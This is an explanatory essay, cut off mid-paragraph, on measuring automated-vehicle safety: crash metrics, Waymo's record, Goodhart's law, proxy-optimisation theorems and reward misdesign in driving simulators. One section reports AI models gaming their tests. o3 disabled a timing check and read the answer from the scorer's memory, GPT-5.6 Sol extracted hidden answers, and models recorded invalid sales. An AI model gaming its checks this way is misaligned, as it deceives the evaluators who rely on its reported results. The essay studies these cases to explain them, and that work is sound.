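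Researchers often judge a crash's severity by signs such as a tow truck or an injury, and automation changes what these signs indicate. In Jang's data, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, even though the automated car was disproportionately the one hit while standing still. Jang attributes this to companies sending a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, whatever the damage.

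Injuries depend on how many people are there to get hurt. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, runs many miles with nobody in the car, and the car was empty in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough to count. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. This benefit is real because an empty car has no passenger to injure, but a company could lower its injuries per mile by driving extra miles with empty cars. Teoh and colleagues point out that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population.

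### Does fault matter?

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Koopman and the law professor Widen (2024) argue against judging a car only on the crashes it causes, because careful drivers also avoid many crashes for which someone else would be blamed. One of their examples draws on a real robotaxi crash. At night, a robotaxi starts to turn across the path of a speeding car. The oncoming car is in a lane marked for turning, so the robotaxi's software predicts that it will slow down and turn, but it continues straight without slowing. The robotaxi makes an emergency stop in the other car's lane, and they collide. The company says that the other driver was more at fault, but a cautious driver would have waited for the car to pass.

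A program scored only on crashes that are legally its fault gains nothing by waiting when it has the right of way. It also has little reason to avoid sudden stops, because the driver behind usually gets the blame. Favarò and colleagues found that early self-driving test cars were rear-ended about twice as often as conventional cars.

The newer data look better. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. The 40 percent figure comes from 13 crashes, and its margin of error just includes no difference. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in only 5 of the 64 crashes, and possibly in 5 more, so counting only crashes that were the Waymo car's fault would leave out most of them. Koopman and Widen want automated vehicles to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes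 and all crashes.

A car can also cause a crash without touching anything. Suppose it brakes for no reason, and the van behind it swerves and hits a cyclist. NHTSA's order counts this as a crash of the car that braked if its driving contributed, or if someone alleges that it did. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its comparisons with human drivers because the human figures come from police records, which don't list vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison consistent, but a program whose objective used the same count would not be penalised for the crashes it provoked between other people.

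### Counts, miles and trips

A fleet has 10 crashes in 10 million miles on city streets, a rate of 1.0 per million miles. The company then adds 10 million easy motorway miles and has 2 crashes on them. The fleet now has 12 crashes in 20 million miles, so its rate has fallen by 40 percent to 0.6 per million, although the city streets are as dangerous as before and the number of crashes has gone up.

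A growing company can cause this dilution without bad faith, simply by expanding to new roads. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, the state's turnpike. A regulator can prevent the dilution by keeping a separate rate for each type of road, or by combining the rates in fixed proportions, whatever routes the company chooses.

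A company can't dilute a plain count of crashes by adding miles, but it can always lower the count by driving less, and would reach zero if it stopped driving. A growing fleet can also look more dangerous simply because it drives more. Waymo's driverless cars covered 70,000 miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, so some increase in crashes was almost certain.

A rate per trip comes closer to what a passenger cares about, and it can conflict with the rate per mile. On the invented roads above, a five-mile trip through the streets leads to 5 crashes per million trips. A detour with 2 miles of streets and 20 of motorway leads to 6 (2 × 1.0 + 20 × 0.2). But the detour has only 0.27 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.0 for the direct route. A program scored per mile would take the detour and expose each passenger to slightly more danger. Scoring per trip removes that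 incentive, but a company could then roughly halve its rate by making every passenger change cars halfway.

The period over which crashes are counted also matters. Waymo's driverless cars had one police-reportable crash in 2021, a rate of 3.05 per million miles, and none in 2022.

### How many miles does it take to show fewer deaths?

Deaths are the outcome that people most want to prevent, but they are too rare to be a useful guide. Suppose that human drivers cause λ deaths per mile and that an automated fleet causes them at the same rate. The chance that the fleet drives m miles without a death is then e<sup>−λm</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when λm is about 3. At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death before an observer could say, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that it was safer than the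 average.

Smaller improvements take far more driving to detect. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause N deaths on average, the actual total typically varies by about √N by chance. A fleet that is 20 percent safer would cause 0.2N fewer deaths on average, and for that difference to stand out from chance at the same level of confidence, 0.2N must be at least 1.645 × √N. N must therefore be at least about 68, which takes some 6 billion miles of driving. Even then, a fleet that really was 20 percent safer would pass the test only about half the time.

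When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance in the same places, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

These calculations assume that crashes happen independently and that the driver stays the same, but neither assumption holds when the driver is software. A company updates its program many times in 200 million miles, and Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update, or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights, could affect hundreds of cars at once. A good record before such an update would be weak evidence of the risk after it.

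Driving 6 billion miles before a program can learn from its score is impractical, so designers use more frequent events as stand-ins for deaths, such as minor crashes, near misses and hard braking. A car may brake hard thousands of times for every serious crash, which gives enough data to compare two versions of the software within days. Koopman and Widen consider it unproven that even minor crashes predict deaths. Hard braking is further removed, since it can mean either that the car detected a child late or that it stopped in time.

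### What companies must report

NHTSA's current crash-reporting order took effect on 16 June 2025 and requires reports until April 2028. It covers crashes in which an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. The five-day deadline also applies to tow-aways if the vehicle can do all the driving itself.

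Companies report less serious crashes of these self-driving vehicles once a month if they expect the damage to exceed 1,000 dollars. Below that amount, they report a crash only if their vehicle was the only one involved or struck the other, which brings some notion of fault back into the count. For example, a company must report a robotaxi that rolls gently into a parked van, but not a van that rolls gently into its robotaxi.

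The previous order covered every crash of a self-driving vehicle, however small. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, part of a 2026 request to continue the scheme for three years, estimates that the new order cuts the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. A company's reported crashes could have fallen after June 2025 even if its cars drove as before. Makers of cars with driver assistance, in which a human remains responsible, also no longer have to report a crash just because the car needed towing, a change that Consumer Reports criticised.

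The order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They had to leave out Cruise, Zoox and the other companies. Companies may also claim that parts of their written accounts are confidential. Nearly all the accounts that Teoh and colleagues read had some redactions, and a few were completely redacted.

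### Waymo's record against human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, which Waymo's own researchers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's summary lists 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82 percent fewer with injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) extended the figures to more than 220 million miles in five metropolitan areas, regardless of fault:

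| Outcome | Waymo (per million miles) | Human benchmark (per million miles) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.06 | 1.11 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

The rate for serious injuries and deaths is based on only three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. By the standard formula for rare events, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 83 to 99 percent, which is a wide range but a large improvement even at the low end.

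Teoh and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in a paper still awaiting peer review. They found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68 percent reduction (95 percent interval: 60 to 75). They left interstates and freeways out of the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two police-reportable crashes.

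The choice of human benchmark makes a great difference. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 7.25. Waymo adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is arguably the fairer test of its cars, since a busy centre is more dangerous than a suburb, but it relies more on modelling. The estimated reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 76 percent by one calculation and 90 percent by the other.

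Both comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that this doesn't show how the cars would compare with an attentive, sober driver. He also points to low speeds, with about half of Waymo's crashes happening on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8 percent of human crashes. Waymo concedes that it can't yet adjust for the time of day because it lacks data on when people drive.

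Koopman and Widen also question comparisons with the average because the typical American car is about 12 years old, while new cars come with features such as automatic emergency braking. If a new automated car beats the average only because of such features, its driving software could be making it more dangerous than the same car driven by a person. A study of liability insurance claims partly addresses this concern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. But liability claims depend on blame, so they are less informative about crashes in which Waymo's cars were struck.

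### Who bears the remaining risk?

Total crashes can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose a city has 80 crashes a year in its northern district and 20 in its southern one. A program lowers the speed limit on the northern ring road, and impatient drivers start cutting through the south. The north now has 50 crashes a year and the south 30. The total has fallen by a fifth, so the program scores well on its objective, but people in the south face 50 percent more crashes than before.

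Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer, and they give a harsher example in which road deaths halve but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They argue that an automated vehicle must be safer than human drivers on average, but should also avoid shifting danger onto vulnerable groups or driving in ways that would count as negligent in a person. A 2020 European Commission report similarly recommends that no category of road user face more risk than before, even if total harm falls.

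Other researchers give the total more weight. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that popularised the case for allowing automated cars on the road once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, because delay would lead to more deaths. The two sides disagree about whether a life saved in one group can make up for a life lost in another, and an objective that adds up deaths assumes it can.

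Checking each group separately also requires much more driving. Human drivers in the IIHS data had 48 times as many crashes overall as crashes involving pedestrians, so a fleet would need about 48 times the mileage to measure its pedestrian rate as precisely as its overall rate. For cyclists, Teoh and colleagues found a Waymo rate 19 percent above the human one, but they had only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62 percent below to 269 percent above. With over four times the mileage, and counting only crashes with injured cyclists, Waymo reports 9 where human drivers would have had 56.

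Someone must also choose the groups. Koopman and Widen suggest road workers, children, older people, wheelchair users and people with darker skin, among others. Each added group makes a false alarm more likely. With twenty groups and a test that has a 5 percent false alarm rate, one group on average would appear worse off even if nobody's risk had changed.

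## Why can optimising a good proxy make things worse?

Because deaths are so rare, designers may use hard braking as a proxy. Suppose a study finds that the drivers who brake hard least often have the fewest crashes, mostly because they look further ahead. Hard braking is then a good sign of danger. But a program that minimises hard braking can get a perfect score by never braking hard, even when a child runs into the road. The study's finding was accurate for people who wanted to avoid crashes, so it need not hold for a program whose only objective is to avoid hard braking.

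In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but some do much more damage than others.

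### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from chance errors in the measure. Suppose a city tries 100 equally safe signal timings for a year, each at a different junction, and each junction averages four crashes a year. By luck, about two of the junctions will have no crashes. A program that picks the timing with the lowest count will pick one used at these junctions, but that junction will probably have about four crashes the next year, like the rest. If some timings really are safer, the one picked will tend to be safer than average, but by less than the difference in crash counts.

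Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, because selecting for an inexact measure always selects partly for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. This form is also the mildest and seems the easiest to correct, because an engineer who knows how much yearly counts vary by chance can discount the winner's lead accordingly.

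In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to conditions that nobody had observed when they chose the proxy. The car that never brakes hard is an example. Sometimes the designers fitted too simple a curve to their data, which is the risk in using the power model at walking pace. In other cases the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes. Leaving a longer gap to the car in front prevents collisions until the gap is so long that other drivers keep cutting into it. This form is harder to foresee because a trial at moderate settings does not reveal it.

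Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure changes its connection to the goal. Suppose owners who have their cars serviced on time crash less, partly because careful people both service their cars and drive safely. If a legislature makes servicing compulsory, more owners will comply, but the law won't make them drive more carefully, so crashes will fall by less than we would expect from the correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a program that scores answers may learn to favour length. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better. In the crudest version, a regulator changes the measure directly. For example, if a police force stops recording minor collisions, the crash count falls.

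Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. If a city tries to prevent crashes by paying contractors for each pothole they fill, a contractor can earn more by making shallow repairs that reopen in the spring. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones, and there were more snakes than before. Companies held accountable for a crash rate have similar opportunities to game it.

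### When does optimisation do harm?

An imperfect measure can still be worth optimising. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on an online forum, considers a proxy that equals the true goal plus random noise of roughly constant size. Choosing the highest score is still the best policy on average, because the highest scores tend to combine good luck with real quality. The city with 100 signal timings loses nothing by adopting the one with the highest score, even if it performs worse than its score suggested. The post concludes that a Goodhart effect requires "much more substantive assumptions".

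One such assumption concerns how large the errors can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Suppose a program estimates crashes for a million speed-limit plans. If every estimate is within a few percent of the true number, the best-looking plan will be a good one. But if a broken sensor occasionally makes a dangerous plan appear to have no crashes, a search through a million plans will rank such plans first.

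Optimising a proxy can also do harm without any measurement error. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails was a reasonable guide to how many machines to install, since more machines made more nails of the same size, but a bad guide to the choice of mould, since a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller. A crash count can likewise safely guide the choice between two headlights that differ only in how well they light the road, but not the choice of speed limit, because a lower limit also lengthens journeys, which the count doesn't measure.

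The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on the starting point. A factory that makes giant, useless nails would improve them by using a smaller mould. But organisations usually adopt any change that improves one thing without harming another, so most have few such changes left to make. Economists call a situation with none left Pareto optimal. From there, any gain on the proxy must make something else worse. This may be worthwhile at first, if the proxy measures something people had neglected, but eventually the losses outweigh the gains.

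### Three goods and nine units

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. A person cares about several goods that compete for limited resources, but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score.

Suppose a city has nine units of money, vehicles and staff for a robotaxi service, and a program decides how to divide them. The city wants to avoid crashes, keep journeys short and serve districts that are hard to reach, such as a hillside with steep, unlit roads. Progress on each goal is proportional to the units spent on it. The true value of the service is the progress on all three goals multiplied together, so a service that makes no progress on one of them is worth nothing. The program's objective multiplies only the first two, because crashes and minutes are easy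 to measure, while nobody records the trips that people on the hillside couldn't make.

| Crash avoidance | Journey time | Access | Proxy (first two multiplied) | True value (all three multiplied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 3.9 |

Between the first row and the second, the proxy and the true value both rise. Anyone running a pilot study over this range would conclude that the proxy works, and within this range they would be right. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. If the program spends x units on each of the first two goods, 9 − 2x are left for access, and the true value is x<sup>2</sup>(9 − 2x), which is highest when x is 3. It falls below its starting value of 20 when x reaches about 3.8, so from that point the city would have been better off without the program. The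 proxy is x<sup>2</sup>, which is highest when x is 4.5, where the hillside has no service and the true value is zero.

The early gains can be larger if some resources start out idle. A city that spends two units on each good and leaves the other three idle has a true value of 8. If the program gives the idle units to crash avoidance and journey time, the true value rises to 24.5 without reducing access. The program would look very successful just before it started taking units from the hillside.

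### The theorems

The first of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two main results is that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every good that the objective omits is at its lowest possible level there. If some access remained, the program could raise its score by moving resources from access to crash avoidance, so it would not yet have reached a final state. The argument doesn't assume that the program aims to harm the hillside, only that access uses resources the program can use elsewhere.

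They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective counts only the first two. The overall value is the sum of the four amounts, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best arrangement is therefore 5 of each, a total of 20. If diversity and well-being can fall to zero, the program ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality, a total of about 14. A site that began with a good balance would end up worse overall, even though its revenue rose.

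The first theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, since an omitted good might hardly matter. The second gives two conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any given level. One condition, called compactness, means roughly that for any level of value, changing the world far enough in any one direction will either require more resources than are available or push the value below that level. This tends to hold when each extra unit of a good is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. The other condition is that some omitted good can fall low enough to cancel the gains. When both hold, the loss occurs regardless of which goods the objective mentions and what method the program uses to optimise.

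In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In one respect it is too weak. He imagines a world whose value is the sum of its happiness and beauty, and a program that maximises only happiness. If the world starts with 2 of each, it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total rises slightly from 4. Compactness holds, but the program does no harm because beauty can't fall below zero. If the world starts with 3 of each, the same program lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25.

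Compactness is also too strong an assumption, because it rules out any measure of value that has a lowest possible level. The robotaxi example supports Neth's point that a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The program makes the service worthless, even though the second theorem doesn't apply because the service's value can't fall below zero.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest possible true value has at least one omitted good above its minimum. The program's final state is then not the best possible, though it may still be better than today's. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy without limit then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. The city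 meets the first condition because the best split gives three units to access, and the second because a service without access is worth 0, compared with 20 today.

Actual Balance gives legislators a question they can discuss without advanced mathematics: would any improvement in crashes and journey times make up for ending all service to the hillside? If they say no, an objective that omits access is dangerous when the program optimising it can reduce access.

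Neth's results also have limits. They describe what happens in the long run, but not how quickly it happens. A program that controls only part of the system may never reach the bad state. The model also applies most directly to objectives that leave goods out, and less well to those that include every good but give them the wrong weights.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two scoring formulas "unhackable" if improving the score on one can never lower the score on the other. If a program may choose any policy, including policies that act partly at random, two formulas are unhackable only when one of them gives everything the same score. But useful unhackable pairs always exist when the program has a finite set of policies to choose from. The safety of a proxy therefore depends on the program's options as well as on the formula.

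Optimising a proxy does serious harm when the objective omits something important, the program can sacrifice it to meet the objective, and nobody stops the program in time. This is narrower than the claim that every measure fails once it becomes a target. Traffic law easily meets the first two conditions, since a speed limit affects noise, pollution, delay and access as well as crashes.

### Can people change the proxy in time?

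Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people should keep updating the objective so that it always includes the goods that would add the most value if increased slightly. When the city's split is (2, 2, 5), an extra unit of crash avoidance or journey time would add 10 to the true value, and an extra unit of access only 4, so the program's proxy is good at that point. At (3, 3, 3), an extra unit of any good would add 9, so the city should stop. By (4, 4, 1), a unit of access would add 16 and a unit of either other good only 4, so a program that still ignored access would be increasing the wrong goods. They show that this method brings improvement if the program wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

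Neth objects that this requires people to know how much each good matters at every stage. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, and a city that could measure access this well might have included it from the start. He prefers a less ambitious approach, in which people watch whether things are improving overall and stop the program when they get worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several related proposals to limit how hard a program optimises. In the example, stopping at (3.5, 3.5, 2) would leave the city with a true value of 24.5, below the best possible but above the 20 it started with.

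Even this requires people to notice the decline and find its cause. Fewer people could be travelling from the hillside because the program withdrew its cars, or because a factory there closed. The harm may also appear only later, for example after families without transport have moved away.

### From a boat race to language models

Researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong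 way, the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) uses the case to explain reward shaping, which gives a program points along the way because the final goal is too distant to learn from. These points can change which behaviour earns the most. One way to prevent this is to deduct as many points for moving backwards as the program earns for moving forwards, so that driving in a circle earns nothing.

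The problem has outlasted the simple programs of that period. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. It distinguishes programs that exploit a badly written reward from programs that break a limit the designers believed their simulated world enforced. It concludes that large models trained on internet data still have both problems and can make them worse. A collection of surprising cases can't show how common the behaviour is, because it leaves out programs that did what their designers wanted.

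In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often specification gaming occurs in language models, mostly from 2025. They built eight tests in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model works in sales on the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, one of the files that should describe the task is empty, and the model can pass a loose automatic check by making up an answer.

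Every model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the tests. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the training raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32 and 170 percent. The increase was much larger on coding tests than on the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting it give up on an impossible task, reduced the rate substantially but didn't eliminate gaming.

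### Misunderstanding the goal and pursuing the score

The boat program had no information about what a race is, so it couldn't have recognised that circling in a lagoon defeated the purpose. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts the boat program with o3, an OpenAI language model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The model instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and disabled the timing check. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

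In other tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploits were what the user wanted, so both explanations apply to the same model. METR also thinks models may treat some tests as games that allow unconventional solutions. But telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. The model still exploited the scoring in 14 of 20 attempts when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. Human testers could earn more money with a better score, but METR knew of only one who had cheated similarly.

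The distinction affects what clearer drafting can achieve. The algorithm that sets speed limits in Tennessee has no information about the purpose of the law, so its designers must put that purpose into the formula. A language model that plans routes for a fleet might be able to explain why a city wants to serve its hillside, but if its training had rewarded only crash figures and journey times, it could still send no cars there.

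In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate their scoring deliberately, but warned that this might change. By June 2026, such behaviour was frequent enough in a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to interfere with METR's (2026) attempt to estimate its time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

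The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. It was about 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable, and adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

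Other tests show much lower rates. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 models in which the newest Claude models never exploited the scoring and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 percent of the time. But a good result can be misleading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put models in simple text-based worlds with a visible score and a hidden measure of safety. In a test of whether a model would let people interrupt it, some models did well on safety only because they misunderstood how the world worked.

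METR warns that penalising a model whenever a second model catches it cheating may teach the first model to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. METR suggests using the second model to find loopholes and then repairing the scoring. *Every Model Cheats* cites a benchmark in which making the test environment harder to exploit reduced exploits by 87.7 percent. For a crash count with a 1,000-dollar threshold, the equivalent repair would be to count the cost of every crash, however small.

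## What have driving systems with written objectives done?

Researchers who train driving software in simulators usually publish at least part of the reward function, so others can check what kind of driving earns points. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, examined 19 reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They took every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from venues that specialise in driving. Of the ten they studied more closely, only one fully described the problem the program had to solve, so they wrote to the papers' researchers for the missing details.

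### Eight checks on a formula

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. Four of them identify flaws. A reward function is flawed if it rewards a way of driving instead of its results, ranks two trips in an order that nearly everyone would reject, accepts more risk than people do, or has a loophole that a trained program has found. The other four are warnings that the function omits something that matters, counts the same thing twice, came from trial and error, or is not fully described.

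Thirteen of the 19 formulas clearly used reward shaping to encourage particular driving habits. Some deducted points for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or having the turn signal on, and one gave points for overtaking. These habits may be sensible on average, though a driver sometimes has to change lanes to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian. A penalty on fuel use could also discourage a driver from accelerating out of danger. Unlike a lane change, though, fuel use is a real cost in itself, and a penalty with the right weight would hardly ever outweigh a collision. One team noticed that its simulated racing cars didn't take the best line around the track, partly because the formula rewarded them for staying in the middle.

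All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the formula's weights or terms until the program drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that this tuning may fit a formula to one test environment and one learning algorithm, with unknown effects elsewhere. The tuning may also explain why they found no loopholes as spectacular as the boat that circled in a lagoon, since researchers who saw such behaviour would have changed the formula.

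### Crashing or staying parked

One check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could estimate both scores for only nine of the ten formulas, because collisions seemed to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

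These are five of the nine, with the score for a completed trip added:

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a town in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Driving around a roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Driving through a town with traffic lights | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving slowly through a crowd | −120 | about −2,342 | −31.4 |

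The scores are estimates because Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths. They print −515.71 for a crash in the crowd, but the formula gives about −2,342, which also fits their later results.

The CARLA formula shows how an objective can rank outcomes in the wrong order. It gives one point for every metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points if the car is completely wrecked, the same amount it gives for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It deducts two points for leaving the lane, 100,000 times as much as for a wreck. A car that crashes after 500 metres therefore keeps nearly all the points it has earned and scores higher than a parked car, which earns none.

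In all nine formulas a completed trip scores highest, so a program that can finish safely scores best by doing so. The order of the other two outcomes matters when it can't. In thick fog, a sensible driver might stay at home, but a program with the CARLA formula would score better by setting off, even if it were certain to crash halfway. Nobody used these programs to drive passengers, and one of the seven failures came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

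### How much risk does a formula accept?

The two formulas that ranked the outcomes correctly could still reward driving that crashes too often. To check for this, Knox and colleagues calculated what they call the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying put earn the same score on average.

The intersection formula deducts 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and adds one point when the car reaches the other side.

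1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit uses 100 steps and scores −1.
2. A successful crossing takes an assumed four seconds, or 20 steps, so it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
3. A crash halfway across comes after ten steps and scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
4. If the car succeeds with probability p, driving and waiting are equally good when −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p). Solving this gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835.

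Driving therefore scores better than waiting whenever the risk of a crash is below 16.5 percent, or about one in six. At that risk, the car makes about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores as well as waiting even if the car crashes once every 110 metres.

The time limit affects this result as much as the weights do. The researchers allowed 60 seconds at intersections where something blocked the car's view, and waiting that long loses three points instead of one. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, the acceptable risk of a crash under the formula rises to about 35 percent, even though the car can see less at these intersections.

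Knox and colleagues compared the indifference points with police-reported crashes among American drivers. Drivers aged 50 to 60 had the fewest crashes per kilometre, and those aged 16 and 17 had the most. To estimate the rate for drunk teenagers, they multiplied the teenagers' rate by 37, a published estimate of how much alcohol raises the risk. American law lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, so the rates for teenagers and drunk teenagers give a rough range for the risk society accepts.

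None of the nine formulas required a car to drive more safely than a drunk teenager. The strictest, for driving through a crowd, allowed one collision every 1.02 km, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times as often as drunk teenagers crash. Underreporting of minor collisions to the police can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

A designer could increase the collision penalty. For the intersection formula to accept no more than one collision per 100,000 km, the penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about nine million. The objection is that a program that has just begun to learn crashes often, so with such a large penalty it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but would solve it in training, either by starting with a program that already drives fairly well or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the program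 improves. In their view, the formula should state what people want from driving, which doesn't depend on how well the program currently drives.

### What is one collision worth?

Later designers have continued to use small penalties. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, trained a program with this formula:

r = 1.5·Δx + 0.5·v/v<sub>max</sub> − 5 (if the car collides) + 10 (if it arrives)

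Here Δx is the distance the car has moved along its lane since the previous step, v is its speed and v<sub>max</sub> is its top speed. Over a whole trip, the first term adds up to 1.5 times the distance covered. The speed term has no unit, because it divides one speed by another, but the value of the first term depends on the unit of distance, which the formula doesn't specify.

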